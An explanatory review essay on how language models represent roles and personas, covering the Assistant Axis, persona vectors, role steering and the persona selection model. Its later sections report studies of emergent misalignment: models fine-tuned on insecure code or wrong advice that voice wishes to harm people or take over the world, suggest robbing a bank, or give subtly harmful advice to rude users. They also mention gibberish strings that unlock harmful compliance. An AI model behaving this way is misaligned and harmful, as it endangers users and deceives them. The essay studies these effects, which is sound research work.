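A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each token, every layer takes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, adds a value to each and passes the list on. The activations change with the text, unlike the numbers learned in training, which stay fixed. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, just as two numbers give a point on a map.

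Suppose the list has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) in the default assistant's answers and (5, 2) in answers given as a cardiologist. The difference, (2, 1), is a direction that represents the role. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding (2, 1) at every token would move the activations of a model with no role prompt from the default average toward the cardiologist's. If the answers then sounded more like a cardiologist's, that would be evidence that the direction influences the output and isn't just correlated with it.

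Principal component analysis summarises how a large set of points varies. Among a thousand adults, for example, height, arm length and leg length would mostly rise and fall together, so a single "size" direction would capture most of the differences. This direction is the first component. Each later component is the direction that captures most of the remaining variation while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. If the variances along the three components are 8, 1.5 and 0.5, the first explains 80% of the variation.

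### A map of 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues applied these methods to 275 roles, from lawyers and gamers to oracles and hive minds, in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another model to write five system prompts for each role, along with 240 questions to ask every role. Different characters should answer these questions differently, such as one about how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each of the three open models gave 1,200 answers per role.

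A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model being studied had taken on the role fully, partly (still calling itself an AI) or not at all. The researchers discarded the last group. For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in the full role-play answers, and did the same for the partial ones, leaving out any group with fewer than ten answers. They then ran a principal component analysis on these averages, of which there were 377 to 463 for each model.

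It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was nearly the same in all three models. When the researchers compared how closely each role lined up with it, the correlation between any two models was above 0.92. This component ran from fantastical characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Later components were less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, while in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles.

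The default assistant was almost at one end of the first component. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearest end, while on each of the next nine components it was at least 0.27 away. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis", which is the default assistant's average activation minus the average across all fully played roles. This axis points in much the same direction as the first component.

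The role components also accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations across 18,777 chatbot answers to ordinary users. The rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar. The role components partly reflect subject matter too, since a ghost's answers mention death more often than a reviewer's do.

The choice of roles also affects the components. The list includes many roles that no person could hold, so it isn't surprising that the largest difference is between these and helpful professionals. A list of 275 medical specialties would give a different first component, perhaps one that ran from surgeons to psychiatrists.

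### Where professions lie

Many professions are close to the default assistant on the axis. The 50 nearest roles included researcher, debugger and lawyer. Models given one of these roles typically offered the relevant expertise but still described themselves as an AI. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it named the laboratory that developed it. After they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

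A professional role therefore seems to move the model along the main axis much less than the role of a ghost or a bard does. This might help explain why expert roles rarely raise test scores much, but the study didn't compare accuracy across roles. Some occupations do lie far from the assistant, and in Qwen "actor" was among the five roles at the opposite extreme. The later components also separate occupations from one another. Qwen's third component, for example, places counsellors and caregivers opposite hackers and spies.

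The default assistant also moves along the axis when nobody has assigned it a role. In simulated conversations, it stayed near its usual position while helping with code or writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. A frightened patient's message might therefore affect a medical chatbot's voice considerably, though none of the simulations was a medical consultation.

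### Does the map come from pretraining?

If pretraining on human writing creates this structure, the structure should also exist in a base model. Lu and colleagues tested this by running the post-trained Gemma's answers through Gemma's base model and repeating the analysis. The first three components closely matched those from the post-trained model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. For each role, the two models' averages had a similarity above 0.99. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the averages for different roles are, because averages from the same network tend to be similar.

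This test is limited because the base model only read text that the post-trained model had written. A bard's answers and a reviewer's differ in almost every sentence, so any good predictor of text would register the difference. The experiment shows that the base model can tell these characters apart when reading, but not that it would arrange characters in the same way when writing as them, or that its main axis would still end at something like the assistant.

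In a second experiment, the base models did write text. The researchers took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant end made helpful human characters, such as consultants, coaches and therapists, more common, and people with a religious purpose less common. The axis evidently has a related meaning in the base models and affects what they write. But because it came from post-trained models, the experiment can't show that it is the main difference between characters in a base model.

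A cleaner test would use only the base model's own writing. Researchers could give the model the openings of documents from many kinds of people, such as a surgeon's memoir or an interview with a plumber, and have it continue each one. They could then extract directions from the continuations and check whether these match the post-trained model's directions and can steer that model.

### Persona vectors

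*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind for character traits. It adapts a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for finding "persona vectors", directions that represent traits such as sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right).

To find a persona vector, researchers write one set of prompts that calls for the trait and another that calls for its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that are coherent and behave as intended. They then average the activations over the tokens of each set and subtract:

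v = h(trait) − h(opposite).

Because both sets of answers respond to the same questions, much of the subject matter cancels out. To steer with the vector, Moskvoretskii and colleagues replace the activations h at one layer with

h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. If c is 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as a typical list of activations.

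Chen and colleagues designed the method for models that follow instructions. For base models, Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead described a character called Alex and a situation, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and had the model continue the text. They did this with 17 copies of OLMo-3 7B saved at different points in pretraining, for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

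Directions that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherently. The traits developed at different rates, and the humour direction was still weak at the end. The directions kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Even so, directions from early in pretraining could steer the fully post-trained model. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, although its earliest available copy came from 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

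This is better evidence than the Gemma comparison, because the directions came from text the base model wrote. But it covers four traits and no professions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the evil direction developed quickly because evil behaviour is simple and common online. A cardiologist's voice is neither simple nor common there, so its direction might take much longer to form.

The researchers also tested whether a direction works across different kinds of text, as an archetype should. They extracted separate "evil" directions from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, then used each to steer all three kinds of text. This significantly increased the trait in every combination except using the dialogue direction to steer stories. The story direction, for example, raised the trait's score in dialogues by 25.5 points out of 100. So the model seems to represent something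 about a character that stays the same across these kinds of text, at least for a trait as broad as evil.

Marks and colleagues describe related evidence from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Features found in a base model usually still work in its post-trained version. Features for sarcasm and secrecy are active when people in the pretraining text show those traits, and when researchers add these features to the assistant's activations, it becomes sarcastic or secretive. Researchers have also linked a feature of this kind to the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning.

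### Directions for professions

A direction for "cardiologist" might represent only the subject of hearts and not the profession. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) designed a way to separate the two. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B six roles, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a cashier and an athlete. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. For each question, the researchers then subtracted the default assistant's activations from the role's.

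The lawyer's direction persisted in answers about sport, which suggests that it represents more than legal subject matter. In Qwen, a role's direction computed from answers about its own field had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with its direction from other fields, compared with 0.37 between different roles. The gap was smaller in Llama, at 0.77 and 0.55. Even the directions for the two corporate law roles were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama. The role prompts described each occupation's habits and ways of reasoning, so the directions may partly represent those instructions rather than what the models associate with a job title alone.

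Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then steered the models and had a judge check whether the answers were coherent and fully in role. In Qwen, the share of answers that passed rose from 9.3% to 32.0%, while a random direction of the same size made no significant difference. These shares are low partly because a lawyer has little reason to sound like one when answering a question about sport. A role prompt did about as well overall, at roughly 35%, and much better on questions from the role's own field (80.0% against 55.6%). Combining the prompt with weak steering generally worked best, but it made the answers slightly less coherent and didn't stop the role from fading over 30 turns of conversation.

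Steering barely worked in Llama. It raised the share by at most 7 points, and role prompts did about 20 points better. Yet Llama's directions were stable and distinct, so a network can represent a role clearly without the direction giving much control over its answers. A direction for writing in French also worked in Qwen and failed in Llama, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to roles. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared methods on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. According to Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, it also found that prompting beat steering for character types that included occupations.

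All six role directions in the first study shared a part, which made up 36% to 84% of their squared length. When the researchers steered Qwen with only the part specific to each role, they got 16.9 points of the 22.8-point gain, and the shared part alone gave 4.4 points. The shared part might represent a general move away from the default assistant, but the researchers didn't compare it with the Assistant Axis.

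### Manner or knowledge

The judge in that experiment graded how well the model expressed a role, not whether its statements were true. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) also measured style in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, but they studied how the model represents the user's expertise, not its own role. They found a direction for this expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by self-described beginners. Steering toward expertise generally made the answers harder to read, with longer sentences and words, and steering the other way made them easier. A role prompt might affect style partly in this way, if asking for a cardiologist makes the user seem knowledgeable, but the study didn't test that.

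In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether role prompts change medical reasoning. They gave models ten medical roles, from student to senior doctor, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. In the open Qwen2.5 models, they found the individual activations, which they call neurons, that changed most between a role prompt and a neutral one, and set them to zero. If students and senior doctors relied on different neurons, zeroing the student's neurons should harm the student's answers more than the senior doctor's.

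The harm was similar whichever role the neurons came from, and the role prompts did not reliably improve accuracy. Differences between roles appeared mainly in the early and middle layers and shrank in later ones. Liang and colleagues conclude that the roles change style but leave reasoning largely the same.

Their method could miss some differences because it selects neurons by the size of the change and ignores its sign. If the student's role raises an activation by 2 and the senior doctor's lowers it by 2, the method picks the same neuron for both. Directions keep the sign, which may be one reason Sampedro Mazon and colleagues could separate such similar roles. The neuron experiment is therefore better evidence against separate sets of neurons than against any difference in how the network processes a question.

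*How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* reports a similar pattern across layers when models judge how relevant documents are to a search. Information about the role appeared mostly in early layers and combined with the task instructions in middle layers, but interacted little with the search query or the documents. If medical questions work the same way, a role could change how the model approaches the task with little effect on which facts it recalls.

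*Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. The researchers built steering directions from sparse autoencoder features that respond to role prompts, such as one for a mathematics teacher. Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 31.9% to 39.8%, and Gemma 2 9B's on a set of arithmetic word problems from 37.5% to 45.1%. It also did better than the role prompt itself in most settings.

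These gains are large, but the starting scores are surprisingly low. The much smaller model that Gao and colleagues trained with web addresses scored far higher on CommonsenseQA, although the testing methods may have differed. Llama had probably learned more of the answers than its 31.9% score reflects, so steering may have helped it finish its reasoning or give its answer in the required form. That would still improve its accuracy, but without adding knowledge. To show that the role itself mattered, researchers would need to compare these results with equally strong steering toward an unrelated profession.

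Steering can also change how certain a model's answers sound. Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, amplified neurons that respond to roles and found that this controls how decisive the answers are, which they distinguish from whether the answers are right. In models that lacked the relevant knowledge, amplification produced "unwarranted certainty". The epilepsy specialist's role had a similar effect on Mixtral. This could leave a patient who asks about chest pain worse off, because the model would be less likely to express uncertainty when it can't identify the cause.

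## What later training does to the voices

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects one of these, the Assistant, and refines its traits, which largely determine how the finished product behaves. Under this account, post-training can also teach new skills, such as using an unfamiliar format to operate software.

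It also offers a way to predict the effect of a training example. If the example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, training should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer x with y. The arithmetic is the same as for a role prompt, except that the evidence about the author comes from training examples, so its effect lasts beyond a single conversation.

### From one habit to a kind of person

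In the best-known test, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect is smaller than its reputation suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected for interesting results, but only 6% on its 48 pre-registered questions.

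Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model in a harmless habit, using archaic names for birds. The model's output then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Someone who used those bird names probably lived in the nineteenth century and would have given that number.

The same inference can be written out for the insecure code. In this invented example, three kinds of character might be answering:

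| | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of adding a flaw nobody asked for | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Share after one such answer | 25% | 53% | 21% |
| Share after three | 0% | 38% | 62% |

The table starts with five times as many careless characters as malicious ones, which accounts for the objection that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. The malicious share still rises from 1% to 21% after one example, because malicious characters add security flaws like these more often than careless ones do. If careless characters added them more often, the malicious share would eventually fall. The prediction therefore depends on whether the flaws in the training data look like sabotage or like ordinary mistakes.

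Suppose next that the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class. All three characters would now comply about equally often, so the answer is no evidence of which one is writing, and the shares stay at 94%, 5% and 1%. Training on the same code should then do little harm. Adding such a request to the training prompts is called inoculation prompting, and it mostly works. In an experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 35.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the training prompts gave an educational reason for the code. Models trained with the educational reason still learn the habit, but without the character that usually goes with it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they write insecure code about as often as models trained without that reason.

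But the protection weakened when the test prompt also mentioned an educational purpose, with the rate in the first study rising from 0.6% to 7.3%. The rate stayed close to zero when the training answers came from GPT-4.1 instead of Claude, so the problem may depend on how much the training answers differ from what the model would have written anyway.

The table shows the direction of the change better than its size. Taken literally, it predicts a malicious share of almost exactly 100% after 6,000 examples, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o answered most questions normally. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it too strong to say that fine-tuning is nothing more than this kind of updating.

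### How reliable the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and compared versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became more misaligned. Only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. Three others did so in one run.

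The timing of the misalignment fits poorly with the persona selection model. If insecure code is evidence of a bad character, the character should change as the model learns to write such code. But in one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest open model, had learned 93% of the coding habit after 8 of the 40 training steps and showed no significant misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long. However, their test could have missed a slight change in character by step 8, so the two explanations may be compatible.

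Training on bad advice produces the effect more readily than training on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers from any one field caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers, which contained more technical detail, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A developer who fine-tuned a medical model on plausible but wrong cardiology could therefore also change how it behaves on unrelated topics.

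Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers without showing it any examples, and it became misaligned in many of the fields they tested. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a different character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number per answer, which is too little information to specify a villain in detail, so it seems more likely that the training strengthened a character the network could already represent.

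### A feature for bad characters

To look for that character, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning. Of the ten that controlled the misbehaviour best, the most effective was one they named the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Marks and colleagues stress that this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

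This is some of the best evidence for the persona selection model, because it connects a change in fine-tuning to something the network had already learned from human writing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports related evidence from a different method. The researchers extracted a set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so that training could not have produced them.

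Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to particular documents. They found similar features in four open models. One feature could cause misalignment in up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found stories about villains, domination and cruelty. Training on these stories again did not reliably bring out the character, though it should have if the stories had taught it. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did so reliably.

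One explanation is that a story about a villain reveals little about its narrator, while an answer in a dialogue shows how the Assistant behaves. Another is that the wording of machine-written text matters for reasons unrelated to character. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only in special cases, such as when the starting model was already slightly misaligned. Nearly all the dramatic results in this field come from synthetic data.

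Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training data. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to more similar prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. If the model had simply turned evil, its answers should be harmful whether or not the prompt resembles the training data. The format of the training data shouldn't matter either, but when the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or made similar changes to other datasets, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

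Li and colleagues also tested models that were only told to be evil, and found almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08). But the correlation was −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another, so prompted characters also depend on the question, in ways that differ between models. These results refute the cruder idea that the model's personality changes completely, but they are compatible with the persona selection model, which doesn't require one character for all occasions. The weights in the mixture formula depend on the context, so training on bad medical advice could make a malicious adviser likely when someone asks for advice and leave other situations nearly unchanged.

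*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises a different possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages the network's ability to keep its characters distinct. The paper proposes testing this by adding a training objective that preserves the original characters' answers to questionnaires, then checking whether the Assistant still becomes harmful.

### Traits that pass between similar characters

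If a network groups people into archetypes, teaching it something about one member of a group should affect the others. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another, none of which include an AI. In some, the helper gives good advice until insulted, then switches to subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. With only 100 such stories in the set, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without these stories, the rate with rude users was under 1%.

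The traits spread most easily between characters who resemble each other. In the stories used for another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The default assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. When a system prompt made it dismissive, it talked about crows more. The researchers saw the same pattern in base models fine-tuned on the stories, where they used example dialogues instead of instructions to bring out each personality.

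Since nothing connects helpfulness with bees, the network must have linked the new habit to a type of person. An archetype should work this way, although the types in this study were dispositions, not professions. The closest the study comes to a profession is a set of characters from elite universities. The assistant adopted their habits and moral beliefs more often than those of otherwise identical characters from less prestigious universities. If occupations work the same way, stories about cardiologists who dismiss their patients' worries could affect how the model responds to the prompt "You are a cardiologist".

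The researchers write that their findings may conflict with the persona selection model. On a strict reading of the model, a story about a human helper should not count as evidence about the Assistant, because it is not an example of the Assistant's behaviour. A looser version, in which learning about one character also changes similar ones, is compatible with the result. Marks and colleagues already accept that training can change a character indirectly. They cite an experiment in which a network was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the network responded in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin's answers.

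### Where the persona selection model may fail

Marks and colleagues also cite human-like behaviour as evidence. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. No developer would reward such claims on purpose, so they probably come from training text written by humans.

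Other behaviour fits no plausible character. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered no, and then corrected itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the network's limited ability to portray its character, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a competent chemist. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but it makes their account harder to refute, because any behaviour that seems out of character can count as a bad performance.

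A coin-flip experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, who promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. The model had to complete the user's message, not answer it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model treated the two outcomes as about equally likely in tests of this kind. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. Post-training therefore changes more than which character speaks in the assistant's turn, and it might also change how the network writes in a cardiologist's voice.

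Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what else post-training might create. At one extreme, the network is like a neutral simulator and all goals belong to its characters. At the other, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. In between, it might learn a simple mechanism that switches characters to suit the reward. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray someone who lies about them, or it could switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, which would still mislead the user even though no character lies.

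Anthropic, which published the persona selection model, says it is confident that the account explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or will stay accurate. This depends largely on how much reinforcement learning changes the model. If post-training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has, the characters learned from people should continue to dominate. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence: models in one study struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining text, but small models in another seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The researchers saw no sign that their account became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer this only as an impression.

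Some critics expect the persona selection model to fail under much heavier training. The online essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that weak reinforcement learning may look like selecting a character, since it rewards being careful or helpful, but strong reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the reward, whether or not any person would behave that way. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the model for now but objects that the training text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a network trained far beyond human ability would have to extrapolate its character and might do so badly. Neither source includes an experiment showing where the change would begin. The first argument implies that a heavily trained model prompted to act as a cardiologist might still use a cardiologist's vocabulary while making the kinds of decisions its graders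 had rewarded.

### Fewer voices after post-training

Researchers who simulate a population need a range of voices, whereas a company that sells an assistant usually wants it to sound the same every day. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) therefore used base models in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They collected about 10,000 life stories by asking a model to continue an interview that began "Tell me about yourself". They then put each story before survey questions, so that the model answered as the story's narrator. To represent the American public, they estimated each narrator's age, income and other traits from repeated answers, and matched the narrators to real respondents in three Pew surveys.

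The distribution of answers was up to 18% closer to that of real respondents than with other ways of describing a person, and measures of consistency improved by up to 27%. These figures compare ways of prompting, not base models with instruction-tuned ones. Moon and colleagues' evidence that base models work better is their experience that instruction-tuned models gave short, evasive life stories and chose only positive, helpful actions.

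Kang and colleagues later compared seven base models directly with their post-trained versions. On MAUVE, which measures how closely the models' utterances match real people's, the base models scored close to 1 and the post-trained models scored lower. The post-trained models' repeated attempts at the same reply were also more alike in wording and meaning. Their own text was very predictable to them and human text much less so, while for base models the two were about equally predictable.

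In one task, for example, a simulated traveller has a private list of wishes, and the other speaker opens by asking how the traveller is. The human participant and the base model both replied that they were fine. The post-trained model said it was good, then asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per utterance, while people expressed 0.9. A simulated patient with this habit would list every symptom before the doctor had asked a question, so it would give a medical student poor practice.

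The post-trained models received an instruction to simulate a user, while the base models received only the dialogue, so some of the difference may come from the instruction. The size of the loss also varies. On one measure of how people sequence requests and replies, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B was slightly closer to people than its base model was.

In terms of the mixture formula, Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality largely independent of the context, so that only things like the speaker's goals still vary with it. This can't be entirely right, since role prompts measurably change post-trained models' style and activations. But it would explain why different experts can sound like one assistant with different vocabularies.

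One remedy combines the two kinds of model. A base model writes several candidate replies, and a post-trained model chooses one without editing it. This kept nearly all of the base models' variety, so the loss seems to occur when the post-trained model writes, not when it chooses. Nobody seems to have tried this for expert advice, where a base model's candidates would include the voices of people who are wrong.

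### Learned voices or learned obedience

Two explanations could account for the effect of the sentence "You are a cardiologist" in a prompt. One is that pretraining taught the network how cardiologists write, and the sentence selects that voice. The other is that instruction tuning taught the network to follow instructions, and it treats the sentence as one more instruction.

Hu and colleagues take the second view in their PRISM paper. As evidence, they report that models with more training on system prompts reacted more strongly to roles, losing more accuracy on exam questions but gaining more in safety. They also tested two models that had lost their safety training when they were later trained on another model's reasoning. These models refused none of the harmful requests, even when given the role of a safety monitor. Many people in the pretraining text refuse to do harmful things, so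 if the role simply selected a voice from that text, we would expect at least a few refusals.

These results don't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the models also differed in their pretraining, and Hu and colleagues tested no base models. Experiments on base models show that some of the mechanisms form before instruction tuning. Steering directions for character traits appear early in pretraining, and in *Story Imprinting* base models also transferred habits between similar characters. But when Gao and colleagues gave a suitable web address to a model trained without such labels, its scores hardly changed. A model can learn a voice without strongly linking it to a particular cue.

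The two answers are therefore compatible if pretraining supplies the voice and instruction tuning strengthens the connection between the role sentence and the voice. To find out how much each contributes, researchers could take a base model and its post-trained version and give both the same questions with the same cues. One cue would be the role sentence, and another would be something that real cardiologists' text often follows, such as a journal heading. These invented results show how often each model might use "dyspnoea" per 1,000 words:

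| | No cue | Journal heading | "You are a cardiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Post-trained model | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Here the base model has the voice, since the heading brings it out, but the role sentence barely does. If R is the rate with the role sentence and N the rate with no cue, the part that post-training added is

(R − N) in the post-trained model − (R − N) in the base model,

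or 3.5 − 0.2 = 3.3. If the sentence had worked equally well in both models, the difference would be zero and the first answer would be right. An invented profession would be a useful further test. No network can have learned its voice in pretraining, so if a short description of its habits worked as well as a real job title with the same description, obedience would explain most of the effect.

Comparing base and post-trained models requires careful prompt wording, because post-trained models are trained on a chat format that base models have never learned. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why Llama-3.1-8B agrees with a user's wrong answer, and reran the post-trained model with the base model's phrasing to separate the effect of training from that of wording. The ten components that contributed most at an early stage in the post-trained model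 had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model, so the mechanism existed before post-training and grew stronger. Choosing the ten strongest components in one model exaggerates the contrast somewhat, and across all the early components the increase was nearer a third.

No such comparison seems to have been published for professions, though Zhou and colleagues used matched pairs to study attributes such as tolerance for risk. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B by pruning, which means removing some of a network's connections. The researchers kept the connections most active for a chosen character and scored the pruned model on wealth-seeking. The instruction-tuned model scored 70.5% and the base model 66.0%. Ordinary pruning, which ignores the character, gave scores of 59.5%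 and 54.5%, so selecting for the character added 11.0 points in the tuned model and 11.5 in the base model. On this test, instruction tuning therefore made almost no difference to how well the network kept its characters apart, although the researchers interpret the tuned model's higher score as stronger separation.
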